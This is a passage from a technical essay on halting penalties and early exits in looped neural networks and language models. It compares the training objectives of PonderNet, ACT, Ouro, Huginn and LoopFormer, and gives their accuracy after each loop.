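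When all the halting probability is on step 3, the answers at steps 1 and 2 don't affect the objective and get no training. A time penalty alone rewards a self-terminating procedure for finishing sooner, but not for having a usable answer before it finishes.

An example of a one-shot profile is a yes-or-no question where the network can only guess until step 4, giving losses of 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 and 0. If the per-step penalty τ is below 0.23, the best place to stop is step 4. If τ is above 0.23, the best place is step 1, where the network guesses immediately. No value of τ makes step 2 or 3 the best place to stop.

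Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017), in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, chose an objective of this kind because they wanted a single best number of steps for each input, so that a trained network could stop once the gate's output exceeded 0.5.

Ouro's developers trained its gate a second time with a similar rule. They froze the language model and trained the gate to continue while the latest loop had lowered the loss by more than about 0.005. Because the model is frozen, each loop still produces the same answer, and the training affects only which one the system returns.

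### A divergence penalty spreads the exits

PonderNet's penalty has a different optimum. Define

q(t) = π(t) exp(−ℓ(t)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for ℓ(t) and substituting it into the objective gives

Σ p(t)ℓ(t) + β KL(p ‖ π) = β KL(p ‖ q) − β ln Z.

Z doesn't depend on p, and the divergence from q is smallest when p equals q, so the best p(t) is proportional to π(t) exp(−ℓ(t)/β). Every step with nonzero probability under the prior keeps a nonzero probability, though it may be very small. With the same four losses and a uniform prior, the best exit distributions are as follows.

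| Weight β | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002% | 0.5% | 26.8% | 72.7% |
| 1 | 8% | 22% | 33% | 37% |

At β = 1, every answer gets a substantial share of the training. At β = 0.1, the first answer's share is about one part in 4.5 million, which is practically the same as the zero it gets under a pure time penalty.

The size of β matters only relative to the differences between losses. Two steps whose losses differ by much less than β have similar exit probabilities, while a step whose loss exceeds the lowest by several times β has almost no chance of being the exit. Marchenko and colleagues trained a model with eight loops at β = 0.1, and each loop after the fourth changed the loss by about 0.01 or less. By the formula, a difference of 0.01 changes the ratio of two exit probabilities by only about 10%, and their gate did spread its probability almost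 evenly over loops four to eight.

Zhu and colleagues first used β = 0.1 and then 0.05. On an input like the one in the table, the lower value would put 88% of the probability on step 4 and 12% on step 3. On tokens where the loops hardly differ, the same value spreads the probability widely. *CHASE* (2026), which adds exit gates to looped models with four loops, targets an average entropy of around 1.0 (the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39). The distributions in the table have entropies of 0.61 and 1.27.

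### Inside the geometric prior

PonderNet's geometric prior combines the two kinds of penalty. Since π(t) is proportional to (1 − g) raised to the power t − 1, its logarithm falls by the same amount with every step. Putting this into the definition of the divergence gives

β KL(p ‖ π) = −β H(p) + β c E[t] + constant,

where c = −ln(1 − g) and E[t] is the expected number of steps. The first term is Ouro's entropy bonus, which spreads the exits. The second is a time cost of τ = βc per step, which shortens the runs.

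With g = 1/2 and β = 1, the time cost is 0.69 per step, and the best exit distribution for the four losses is 25%, 35%, 26% and 14%. The most likely stop is step 2, where a pure time cost of 0.69 would put every exit. The entropy bonus spreads the rest of the probability over the other steps. Figurnov and colleagues also used a geometric prior but left out the entropy term, so their penalty reduces to a pure time cost. They note that including it would produce a distribution over stopping times, which they didn't want.

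The time penalty and the spread across steps both scale with β, so a weak prior provides little of either. Banino and colleagues used β = 0.01. With a prior average of ten steps, one of the values they tested, the time penalty is about 0.001 per step. The spread is also narrow. If one step's loss is 0.05 lower than another's, the ratio of its exit probability to its prior probability is about 150 times as large. With a prior this weak, PonderNet is closer to choosing one step per input than its many-step loss suggests. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, found that scoring every step worked in their models only with a stronger prior.

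The time cost also applies to the expected number of steps, which can differ from the number a system runs. Wu and colleagues point out that the standard rule stops processing a token once its exit probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 90%. The distribution in the last row of the table has an expected stopping point of about step 3, but its running total after that step is 63%, so under a 90% rule the network always runs all four steps.

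### Training for a random deadline

An objective for an anytime algorithm can start from the interruption instead of the gate. *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (2017), which introduced the early-exit network MSDNet, assumes that some outside event demands an answer at a random time. The aim is to minimise the expected loss over inputs and deadlines. If D(t) is the probability that the deadline falls at step t, whatever the input, this expected loss is the average over inputs of

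D(1)ℓ(1) + … + D(T)ℓ(T).

The expected loss under a random deadline has the same form as PonderNet's weighted sum of losses. Training with any exit distribution that ignores the input therefore amounts to training for a random deadline. *Impatient DNNs* starts from a distribution over deadlines and derives the weighted loss from it.

*Impatient DNNs* (2016) weights the loss at each of a network's exits by the probability of the corresponding time budget, so the parts that several exits share adapt more to deadlines that are more likely. If an interruption is equally likely at every step, the deadline follows a geometric distribution. The continuous counterpart is the exponential distribution, which *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* gives as an example of a budget distribution.

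But PonderNet trains with the exit distribution as the deadline, not its prior, and the gate can shift that distribution away from bad answers. In the example, a uniform random deadline gives an expected loss of (2.0 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.5)/4, or 1.03, and improving the first answer is a good way to reduce it. With the best gate at β = 0.1, the same four answers give an expected loss of 0.53, because the network almost never stops at the bad ones.

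The rewards for improvement differ even more. If the loss at step 1 falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the random-deadline objective falls by 0.125, while the gated objective falls by about 0.000003, even after the gate adjusts. As the weight β grows, the exit distribution approaches the prior, and the objective trains the network for a random deadline. As β approaches zero with a uniform prior, the objective rewards only the best answer in each run, wherever it occurs.

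### Averaging answers instead of losses

ACT applies its loss to the weighted average of the answers, whereas a per-step loss scores each answer separately. Suppose the right answer is 1, and the network outputs −1 at the first step and 3 at the second, with equal weights. The average is 1, so ACT's loss is zero, although each answer is wrong by 2. With squared error, a per-step loss would be 4 for each answer, and therefore 4 on average.

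For squared error and a right answer y*, the two are related by

Σ p(t)(y(t) − y*)² = (ȳ − y*)² + Σ p(t)(y(t) − ȳ)².

The left side is the average of the losses, and the first term on the right is the loss of the average. They differ by the variance of the answers around their average. ACT's loss leaves out this variance, so the network's answers can differ from step to step without penalty, provided that their errors cancel.

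ACT's training can even make an answer worse. If the right answer is 2 in the same example, the average of 1 is too low, and the gradient raises both outputs. The output of 3 was already too high, so this moves it further from the right answer, whereas a per-step loss would have lowered it.

Graves justified the averaging partly by expecting the weights to concentrate on a single step as training converges. If that happens, the model returns one step's answer, but the answers at the other steps get almost no training. Wu and colleagues' models average states before the readout, and they observe that this kind of loss never scores the single state at which a system would stop. Their models' predictions were clearly worse when read from one state instead of the average.

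Another weakness is that later steps can scale up their outputs to offset their low weight. The network might then incur the penalty for a short run while relying on a long one. Even a looped network, whose steps share their weights, might do this, because its state could contain a count of the steps so far. Graves saw recurrent networks with shared weights learn to do it when the penalty was the expected number of steps.

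Suppose such a network's gate outputs 0.98 at step 1, just below the stopping threshold, then 0 until step 10, where it outputs 1. Step 10 has a weight of only 0.02, so the expected number of steps is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18. If the right answer is 1, the network can output 0 at the first step and 50 at the tenth, and the weighted average is correct. Neither answer is usable alone, and the network is penalized for only 1.18 steps despite running ten. ACT instead penalizes N + R, which is about 10 here. A per-step loss discourages scaling up the output, since 50 scores badly on its own.

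In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) average the probabilities that an image classifier gives at each step and penalize the expected step. A step with a weight of 0.02 can then add at most two percentage points to any class, so scaling up its output can't make up for the small weight. But the averaged answer can be right even when each step alone is wrong. Suppose the image shows a cat. If one step gives 40% to "cat" and 60% to "dog", and another gives 40% to "cat" and 60% to "fox", their equal mixture ranks "cat" first, with 40% against 30% for each of the others.

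### Early answers on hard inputs

Gates let a network stop early on easy inputs and run longer on hard ones. This can leave early answers to hard inputs untrained, and the overall exit distribution can hide the gap. Suppose half the inputs are easy, with a loss of 0.1 at every step, and the other half are hard, with losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 at steps 1 to 4. With a time penalty of 0.2 per step, the best stop is step 1 for the easy inputs and step 3 for the hard ones. Half of all exits are then at step 1, but they all come from easy inputs, so the network gets no training in giving a first answer to a hard one.

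If someone then cuts off every run after step 1, this affects only the hard inputs, whose first answers got no training, because the easy inputs have already finished. A random deadline with the same overall distribution, half at step 1 and half at step 3, would train the answers at both steps on both kinds of input.

The entropy bonus reduces this gap if β is large enough. Zhu and colleagues calculate the entropy separately for each token, so their objective rewards a spread of exits on every token, not just across the text. With a uniform prior and β = 1, the first answer on the hard inputs gets 8% of the weight. At β = 0.1, that share is again negligible, while each step on the easy inputs still gets 25%.

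One can detect the gap by measuring how spread out the exits are for a given input. Kuo and colleagues do this for a learned stopping rule on binary addition. A rule that always runs one step per digit stops at many different times across inputs, but the entropy of its stopping time for any given input is zero. The learned rule's exits moved later as the numbers got longer but remained spread out at each length. Early answers to long additions therefore got less training than early answers to short ones.

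Marchenko and colleagues make sure that every step gets some training on every input by changing the loss to

(1 − ε) Σ p(t)ℓ(t) + (ε/T) Σ ℓ(t).

With ε = 0.05 and T = 3, every step has a weight of at least about 1.7%. This amounts to training the network for the stopping time it selects in 95% of cases and for a uniformly random deadline in the other 5%.

### What the formulas leave out

The calculations so far treat the losses at different steps as separate numbers, but a looped network uses the same weights at every step. Training the answer at step 3 also changes the answers at steps 1 and 2, even when their exit probabilities are zero. This can make the earlier answers worse, or it can improve them, for instance if the network reaches an easy input's final state early and stays there. The middle exit whose loss rose to 10 belonged to a model with small additional weights for each loop,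 which may have let its loss rise further than it could in a fully shared network.

Kuo and colleagues give one condition under which training a network at several steps makes its states at those steps similar. Suppose each input has a single target state, and the loss at every trained step is at least μ/2 times the squared distance from that state. If the average loss over those steps is at most δ, then the average squared distance between the states at two of the steps is at most 8δ/μ. Kuo and colleagues call the assumption strong because a network can often give the same answer from quite different states. The bound applies only to steps that are scored during training.

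The effect of an early step's weight in the loss also depends on the network's capacity. If a network could reach the lowest possible loss at every step independently, a step with 1% of the weight would eventually learn the same answer as it would with 90%. In a real network, the steps share limited parameters and training, so a change that improves a heavily weighted late answer can lower the total loss even if it ruins an early one. How much the early answer suffers depends on the task and the network, so we can't determine it from the exit probabilities alone.

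The losses and exit probabilities also change together during training. With β = 0.1 and a uniform prior, two steps with losses of 1.0 and 0.9 would have exit probabilities of 27% and 73%. The better step then gets more training, and if its lead grows to 0.3, its probability rises to 95%. Zhu and colleagues say this feedback makes exits collapse onto the last step when there is no entropy bonus. Marchenko and colleagues saw exits collapse onto the first loop early in training. They could prevent this or recover from it by raising the learning rate gradually at the start and using a larger β. The collapse didn't show up in the language-modelling loss, so they recommend monitoring the exit distribution directly.

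Even objectives with the same weighted loss can produce different networks. Kuo and colleagues compared a PonderNet-style objective, which scores all steps at once, with a method that samples one step and trains the gate separately by reinforcement learning. The PonderNet-style gate often collapsed to nearly one stopping time despite an entropy bonus, while the sampled version kept its stopping times spread out and did better on addition problems longer than those in training.

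## What kind of training makes early answers usable?

A network trained without a halting penalty may or may not give usable early answers. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) trained two small looped language models on simple stories. One ran four loops on every training step, and the other ran a random number, typically around four. Neither had an exit gate or a penalty for long runs, and the loss covered only the answer after the last loop.

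### Training at a single depth

The fixed-depth model had a loss of 1.97 after four loops, which corresponds to a probability of about 14% for the right token. After one loop the loss was 6.01, or about 0.25%, and after sixteen loops it was 2.50, or about 8%. A contract algorithm behaves this way when its budget is fixed in the weights. The random-depth model had a loss of 1.89 after four loops and 1.88 after both eight and sixteen, so it beat the fixed-depth model even at four loops. Both models reuse the same weights in every loop, so looping alone doesn't make a network usable at other depths.

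A much larger model, Nanbeige-4.2-3B, failed more severely. It applies its whole stack of layers twice, and its developers did not equip it to exit early. When Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) stopped it after the first loop in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, its text became degenerate and its performance fell to zero. By contrast, the smaller Ouro model, whose training scores every loop, solved 59% of a set of school mathematics problems with two loops and 77% with all four.

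A score of zero may exaggerate how bad the first loop's predictions are, since each bad token makes later ones worse. The state might also contain information that the readout can't decode.

Bae, Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Recursive Transformers*, tested whether a better readout would help in another two-loop model. They converted Gemma 2B, an 18-layer language model, into a stack of nine layers that runs twice. After training with a loss on the second loop only, it averaged 51.7% on seven tasks. They then froze the model and trained a small correction to its output layer for use after the first loop. Answers from the first loop averaged 35.0%, compared with about 29% for guessing. When they let all the weights adapt to a modest loss on the first loop, its accuracy reached 47.1%. In this model, useful early answers required changing the computation as well as the readout, although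 a more powerful readout might have extracted more from the first loop.

### Random depth with a loss on the last step

Logan also trained a larger model, with 57 million parameters, on educational web pages. Training typically used around eight loops. The model's loss was 3.80 after one loop, 3.37 after two, 3.22 after four, and 3.20 from eight loops up to 32.

The model gave reasonable answers after one loop, although it was rarely trained to stop there. Under Logan's sampling rule, about one training step in 2,500 runs a single loop, which is about 20 of the model's 49,000 steps. The model must therefore have learned to give these early answers mostly from training at other depths. This may be because, in Logan's measurements, the state approaches a *fixed point*, a state that another loop would leave unchanged. If every loop brings the state closer to the same good end point, training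 for eight loops also improves the answer after two. Training at a single depth doesn't require every loop to do this, since the state only has to be right at that depth.

Logan measured the approach to the fixed point by comparing each token's predictions after successive loops. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them fell from 0.39 at the second loop to 0.0005 at the eighth and 0.0000085 at the sixteenth. The share of tokens whose divergence still exceeded 0.001 was 96% at loop 4, 33% at loop 7, 10% at loop 8 and 0.1% at loop 16. Spaces settled earliest on average and words latest.

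This allows a simple stopping rule, under which the model stops work on a token once its prediction has stopped changing. With this rule, the model matched its eight-loop loss at an average of 4.94 loops. A small classifier that Logan trained to predict when a token would settle needed 7.99 loops to do the same. Running every token for exactly five loops raised the loss by only 0.01, so the simple rule improved only slightly on a fixed cutoff. Logan's test saved no time, because it computed all the loops and discarded the unneeded ones.

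The results for the larger model come from a single training run. Two runs of the smaller model differed by at most 0.03 in loss, far less than the increase in loss when the fixed-depth model stopped early or ran long. Both random-depth models stopped improving at about their typical training depth, four loops for one and eight for the other. Logan hypothesizes that a network's training depths determine how long it keeps improving.

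Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) used the same method on a much larger scale to train Huginn, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. They drew a random number of repetitions for each training step, 32 on average, and scored only the answer after the last one. This amounts to the random-deadline objective from the previous section, with most deadlines far from the first repetition, except that they sent gradients back through only the last eight repetitions of each run to save memory.

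Huginn's accuracy depends on the number of repetitions and the task. SciQ consists of science questions, and MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects. Guessing would score 25% on each of the three tests.

| Test | 1 repetition | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 47.1% | 91.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| HellaSwag | 29.3% | 58.5% | 64.7% | 65.2% |
| MMLU | 23.6% | 24.9% | 29.2% | 31.4% |

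After eight repetitions, Huginn reaches nearly all of its accuracy on SciQ but none of it on MMLU. The prompt also affects how many repetitions are useful. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 repetitions with no worked examples in the prompt, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

Huginn's answers after one repetition are poor partly because it was almost never trained to answer after only one. Its sampling rule picks a single repetition about once in 80,000 training steps, and the whole training run had only 47,000 steps. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of the same network that always ran its core once. After 180 billion tokens of training, this version scored 73.2% on SciQ, while Huginn, stopped after one repetition, scored 54.1%. The network can therefore give better answers after one repetition than Huginn does. Further training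 raised Huginn's HellaSwag score after 32 repetitions from 48.8% to 65.2% by 800 billion tokens, but its score after one repetition was still about 29%.

In an earlier attempt to train Huginn, the network learned to ignore the state it received from the previous repetition, and its predictions were equally good after 1 and 32 repetitions. The extra repetitions contributed nothing, but an anytime test could miss this failure because stopping early would not make the answers worse. A flat performance profile is therefore desirable only if the answers are as good as those of a network that uses its later steps.

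In Logan's small models, training at random depths did not reduce performance at the depth the fixed model was trained for. The effect on Huginn's performance is unknown, because Geiping and colleagues compared it with a one-repetition network, not with one trained at a fixed 32 repetitions.

### Choosing the weight of each step

With per-step losses, developers can decide directly how much an early answer matters. Bae and colleagues trained their two-loop Gemma model for another 15 billion tokens with a loss on both loops, and compared several weights for the first loop's loss relative to the second's. The table also gives *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, on a collection of books (lower is better).

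| Relative weight of first loop | Accuracy after loop 1 | Accuracy after loop 2 | Perplexity after loop 1 | Perplexity after loop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42.1% | 52.4% | 30.4 | 15.2 |
| 0.05 | 46.0% | 52.6% | 20.7 | 15.3 |
| 0.10 | 47.1% | 52.5% | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| 0.30 | 48.5% | 52.2% | 17.6 | 15.8 |
| 0.50 | 49.8% | 50.5% | 16.7 | 16.6 |

Even a weight of 0.01 on the early loss makes the first loop far better than a new readout on the frozen model does. Raising the weight to 0.05 adds 3.9 points to the first loop's accuracy and 0.2 to the second's. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that an early loss can help both answers, but 0.2 points is a very small difference, and the second loop's perplexity gets slightly worse with every increase in the weight. A safer reading is that improving the early answer does very little harm to the later one at first, but does more as the weight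 grows. Going from 0.30 to 0.50 adds 1.3 points to the first loop and takes 1.7 from the second.

The second loop's accuracy was 51.7% before this extra training, so even at a weight of 0.30 it ended higher than it began, probably because of the additional 15 billion tokens. The timing of the early loss also mattered. When Bae and colleagues included it from the start of the conversion, with a weight of 0.1, final accuracy was 50.2%, 1.5 points lower than with the same amount of training and no early loss.

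Sharing weights between loops seems to improve the early answer. Bae and colleagues tried giving each loop its own small weight corrections. In a model based on Pythia, another small language model, medium-sized corrections raised the final accuracy from 45.4% to 46.2% but lowered the first loop's accuracy from 42.0% to 37.8%. They suggest that with fully shared weights, training the last answer also trains the earlier one, whereas separate corrections let the first loop specialise in preparing for the second.

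Training with a loss after every step doesn't always make the final answer worse. Farsang, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *Reshape and Recur*, looped *state-space models*, networks that read a long sequence by updating a compact state. They trained some with a loss after only the last repetition and others with equally weighted losses after every repetition. Neither method gave consistently better final accuracy on their time-series tasks. They also let a model trained with six repetitions stop once its prediction barely changed from one repetition to the next. It typically stopped after two to five repetitions, with similar accuracy.

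### Weights that follow the losses

Choosing loss weights by hand becomes harder when a network has many exits. In *Learning Anytime Predictions in Neural Networks via Adaptive Loss Balancing*, Hu, Dey and colleagues (2019) studied image classifiers with exits at many depths. For comparison, they trained a separate network for each depth, with a loss only at that depth. In general, no single set of weights can match all of these separate networks, because improving one exit eventually makes another worse.

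Equal loss weights might seem neutral, but they favour the early exits. Early answers are worse, so their losses and gradients are larger, and they dominate the training. Hu and colleagues instead make each exit's weight inversely proportional to its own recent average loss. If ℓ(t) is now the average loss at exit t over the training data, this is equivalent to minimising

ln ℓ(1) + ln ℓ(2) + … + ln ℓ(T),

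because the gradient of ln ℓ(t) is the gradient of ℓ(t) divided by ℓ(t). A 10% reduction in any of the losses then counts equally, whether it is a reduction from 2.0 to 1.8 or from 0.5 to 0.45.

For average losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, the adaptive weights are about 10%, 19%, 32% and 39% of the total. These are close to the exit probabilities that an entropy bonus with β = 1 gives for the same losses. But Hu and colleagues use the same weights for every input, so their method trains first answers on hard inputs as much as on easy ones. A learned gate may not do this.

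The next table shows how many more errors the anytime networks made than the specialised ones, averaged over twelve networks on three sets of small images. "Rising" weights increase steadily from 0.25 at the first exit to 1 at the last.

| Loss weights | After 1/4 of the computation | 1/2 | 3/4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 15% | 16% | 19% | 19% |
| Rising | 26% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Adaptive | 33% | 10% | 4% | 3% |

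If a specialised network is wrong on 10% of pictures, the error rate at full depth would be about 11.9% with equal weights and about 10.3% with adaptive weights. However, the adaptive method gives worse early answers. In a separate test, mixing in a small amount of equal weighting cut errors at a quarter of the computation by 20% and raised final errors by 2.4%, both in relative terms.

On ImageNet, switching MSDNet from equal to adaptive weights lowered its final error rate from 24.3% to 24.0% but raised the rate at a quarter of the computation from 33.9% to 35.8%. These differences are much smaller than those on the small images. Hu and colleagues argue that a small gain in final accuracy is valuable because developers would otherwise need a much larger network to get it. A smaller MSDNet with adaptive weights had a final error rate of 24.5%, close to the larger one's 24.3% with equal weights,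 and used about a third less computation.

### A sequence of deeper networks

Because their networks were weakest early in a run, Hu and colleagues proposed running several in order, each b times as deep as the last. The smaller networks give the first answers, and a larger network's answers replace them at the point where earlier tests on a validation set showed the larger network to be better.

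This resembles the doubling construction, which restarts a contract algorithm with twice the budget each time, but these networks can also answer before they finish. Suppose the networks have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers. The 16-layer network starts after 15 layers of computation. If it could answer only at the end, after 31 layers in total, the ratio of total computation to the depth of the last finished network would reach 31/8, or 3.88, as in the doubling construction. If its answers are good throughout its second half, it overtakes the 8-layer network after 15 + 8 = 23 layers, and the ratio reaches only 23/8, or 2.88. As the networks grow, the two ratios approach 4 and 3.

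In general, if each network is close to the best possible from a fraction 1/b of its depth onwards, the worst-case ratio is

2 + 1/(b − 1).

A network that gives good answers from a quarter of its depth onwards allows b = 4 and a ratio of 2.33. The ratio never gets below 2, because each new network must compute as many layers as its predecessor had before overtaking it. A looped network avoids this repeated work by continuing from its current state.

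The bound of 4 for contract algorithms still holds, because Hu and colleagues beat it only with networks that are already anytime for part of their run. In their ImageNet test, a sequence of networks with 26, 50 and 101 layers gave better early answers than a single 50-layer anytime network, but its later answers were noticeably delayed. Each network's final quality is unchanged, so the drawback of the sequence is the extra time it takes. They recommend the sequence mainly where small networks already achieve most of the possible accuracy.

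### Giving the network its budget

*LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026) trains a looped language model that receives its budget as an input. Each run goes from time 0 to time 1. Before each loop, the model receives the current time and the size of the next step, and the step sizes must add up to 1. The steps are normally equal, so each has size 1/8 with a budget of eight loops and 1/2 with a budget of two.

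Each training batch includes a full run and a shorter one with a random number of loops. The loss is

L(full) + 0.1 L(short) + 0.1 C,

where the first two terms are the prediction losses at the end of each run. C measures the distance between the end of the short run and the end of the full run. Its gradient changes only the short run, so it pulls the short run towards the better answer and not the reverse.

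LoopFormer is therefore a learned contract algorithm. The first loop of a two-loop run differs from the first loop of an eight-loop run because its step is four times as large. Stopping an eight-loop run after two loops gives a state at time 0.25, but the training losses apply to states at time 1. LoopFormer's good results at short budgets therefore don't imply that it can be interrupted.

Ciccone and colleagues compared it with other networks that apply three layers up to eight times. Two always ran eight loops, and one of them also received the loop number as an input. Another was trained for early exits but received no budget. The table gives perplexity on a large collection of mixed text, with average accuracy on ten tasks in brackets.

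| Network | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth | – | – | 10.9 (42.9%) |
| Fixed depth, with loop number | – | – | 10.4 (44.7%) |
| Early exits, no budget | 12.6 (41.0%) | 11.7 (42.6%) | 11.6 (42.9%) |
| LoopFormer | 14.3 (40.4%) | 11.1 (43.7%) | 10.3 (44.8%) |

The network with plain early exits barely improves after four loops, and at eight its perplexity is higher than the plain fixed-depth network's, a difference of about 0.06 in loss. This disagrees with Logan's finding that flexible depth does not reduce quality, although the two experiments differ in architecture, data and size. LoopFormer is slightly better at eight loops than either fixed-depth network, so flexibility does not reduce its final quality, but the second run in every batch means training takes more compute. At two loops, the plain early-exit network is better than LoopFormer on both measures.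 Its loss is 0.13 lower than LoopFormer's at two loops and 0.12 higher at eight.

At two loops, LoopFormer also does much worse than an ordinary network built for that amount of computation. A six-layer network without loops has a perplexity of 11.1, compared with LoopFormer's 14.3, though it has twice as many layers to store.

LoopFormer users can choose the step sizes as well as the number of loops. For a budget of four loops, Ciccone and colleagues tried every schedule whose steps were multiples of an eighth and added up to one. The best and worst schedules differed by about 1.4 in perplexity and 1.3 points in accuracy. The best ones took large steps first and small ones later.

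A user who doesn't know the deadline could still apply the doubling construction to LoopFormer, but would get the eight-loop answer only after 15 loops.

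## Do halting penalties change the algorithm or only the stopping time?

A halting penalty can lead a network to use fewer steps in at least three ways. The network may run the same computation as before and stop sooner. It may learn a different computation that finishes faster. Or it may become an anytime algorithm, with better early answers than it would have without the penalty. Published results often give only the average number of steps and the accuracy at the stopping point, which isn't enough to tell these outcomes apart. The invented example below gives a network's accuracy on four-way multiple-choice questions when it is forced to stop at each step.

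| Network | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Usual stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 25% | 25% | 60% | 70% | step 4 |
| Same computation, stopped sooner | 25% | 25% | 60% | 70% | step 3 |
| Faster computation | 25% | 25% | 70% | 70% | step 3 |
| Anytime computation | 45% | 60% | 70% | 70% | step 3 |

The last two networks both score 70% in three steps, so they can only be told apart by forcing them to exit at step 1 or 2. A network can also be both faster and anytime. Two networks must be computing different things if their accuracy curves differ, and may be even if the curves are identical.

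### A new stopping rule for a frozen model

Ouro's second training stage, in which Zhu and colleagues trained only the exit gate of the frozen model, is a clear case of the same computation stopped sooner. For each token, they measured the improvement I, the amount by which the latest loop had lowered the loss, and set the gate's target probability of continuing to

σ(50 × (I − 0.005)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of 90%, and no improvement gives 44%.

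The target is based on the improvement from the latest loop, so it works best when loops have diminishing returns. Suppose the model can only guess until loop 4. Loops 2 and 3 bring no improvement, so a gate that matched its targets would stop at one of them 81% of the time, before the model could find the answer.

At an average of 2.5 loops on MMLU, the retrained gate reached 66% accuracy and the gate from the first training stage reached about 64%. Running every question for two loops gives 60.4%, and running every question for three gives 66.7%. Randomly assigning half the questions to each depth would therefore give 63.6%, so at this average the original gate is hardly better than chance at choosing which questions need more loops. A simple rule that stops once the state barely changes came within one or two points of the retrained gate.

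Even with frozen weights, stopping early on one token can affect the outputs for later tokens. At each loop, the model processes a token using the internal states of earlier tokens from the same loop. If computation for a token actually stops after loop 2, it has no state for later tokens to use at loop 3. Mishra and colleagues filled this gap with the stopped token's last available state. With this method, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model averaged 58.0% on four sets of questions that require written answers, using an average of 2.63 loops per token. It scored 35.8% with two loops for every token, 60.5% with three and 64.2% with four.

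The same method failed badly on the 2.6-billion-parameter base model when tokens in the prompt could also stop early. Mishra and colleagues traced the failure to the beginning of the prompt. Running just the first two tokens for all four loops restored most of the performance. Stopping early on one token can therefore ruin the text that follows, even if it seems harmless for that token.

### Training the gate and the model together

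In Ouro's first training stage, the gate and the language model learn together, so the penalty can affect the answers as well as the stopping time. Without the entropy bonus, exits shift toward the last loop because deeper loops usually have lower losses, and loops with more exits then receive more training.

In a 776-million-parameter model with up to four loops, Zhu and colleagues found that a uniform prior led to a lower training loss than any of nine geometric priors, and the gap grew as the geometric prior favoured early exits more strongly. This doesn't show that the geometric priors made the individual answers worse. The training loss averages over exits, so exiting earlier more often can raise it even if the answer at each exit stays the same.

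A fairer comparison holds the average number of loops equal. Zhu and colleagues report that the uniform prior also gave better accuracy under this condition, but they give no figures. The prior may have improved the answers themselves or the selection of which loop's answer to use. Forcing the model to exit at a set loop would separate the two explanations.

### Ouro's accuracy after each loop

Zhu and colleagues forced the finished Ouro models to stop after each loop. They also trained the base models further on worked solutions to produce reasoning models. The next table compares the base models' results on MMLU with the reasoning models' results on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult competition problems.

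| Model and test | 1 loop | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B base, MMLU | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 66.6% | 65.8% | 65.3% | 64.5% |
| 2.6B base, MMLU | 51.6% | 67.6% | 73.6% | 74.6% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| 1.4B reasoning, OlympiadBench | 2.2% | 59.7% | 70.7% | 71.6% | 72.3% | 69.5% | 69.0% | 66.8% |
| 2.6B reasoning, OlympiadBench | 19.0% | 68.6% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.2% | 57.6% | 39.3% |

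Up to loop 4, the base models' results on MMLU fit the description of an anytime algorithm well. The smaller model's first answer is also respectable for the computation it uses. Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, which has no loops, scores 39.9%, and the smallest Llama 3.2 scores 45.5%. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scores 61.0%, after training on more than twice as much text.

Accuracy varies widely between subjects. In formal logic, it is 24% after one loop, about what guessing would give, and 58% after four. Over the same loops, it rises from 31% to 79% in elementary mathematics and from 57% to 88% in marketing. Ouro's first answers are therefore least useful on subjects that require several steps of reasoning.

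The smaller reasoning model almost never solves an OlympiadBench problem with one loop. MMLU needs only a choice among four options, whereas a competition problem needs a long written solution in which every token depends on those before it. A first-loop answer can be tolerable for one token but useless over a long generation, because small error rates compound. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, each with an independent 0.1% chance of containing a fatal mistake. The whole solution succeeds 37% of the time. If the chance of a mistake rises to 0.4%, success falls to 2%.

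OlympiadBench is also harder than MMLU, and the reasoning models have had extra training, so compounding errors may not explain the whole difference. But the result shows that next-token accuracy is a poor substitute for testing complete solutions. Olszowiec and colleagues found that the same 1.4-billion-parameter reasoning model predicted the text of mathematics problems slightly better after its first loop than after its last. But when it had to write its own solutions, it scored 2% with one loop and 72% with four.

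The second loop accounts for most of this difference. After two loops, the smaller base model has achieved 83% of its eventual gain over guessing on MMLU, and the smaller reasoning model reaches 83% of its four-loop score on OlympiadBench. Both are usable at that point, but a system that might be stopped after any loop would still be unreliable for long answers.

### Beyond four loops

All four scores in the table are lower at loop 8 than at loop 4. The base models lose two or three points on MMLU, while the larger reasoning model loses almost half of its score on OlympiadBench. Extra loops can therefore make a good answer worse, as they did in the fixed-depth networks of the previous section.

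Zhu and colleagues describe loops 5 to 8 as extrapolation beyond the depth used in training, which is only partly true of the smaller model. They trained it with eight loops for the first 3 trillion tokens, then reduced the number to four because training had become unstable. They then made the larger model by duplicating the layers, from 24 to 48. Four loops of the larger model apply as many layers as eight loops of the original, so its loops 5 to 8 go deeper than anything in its training. This may help explain why the larger reasoning model gets so much worse at eight loops and the smaller one does not, although the two models also differ in size.

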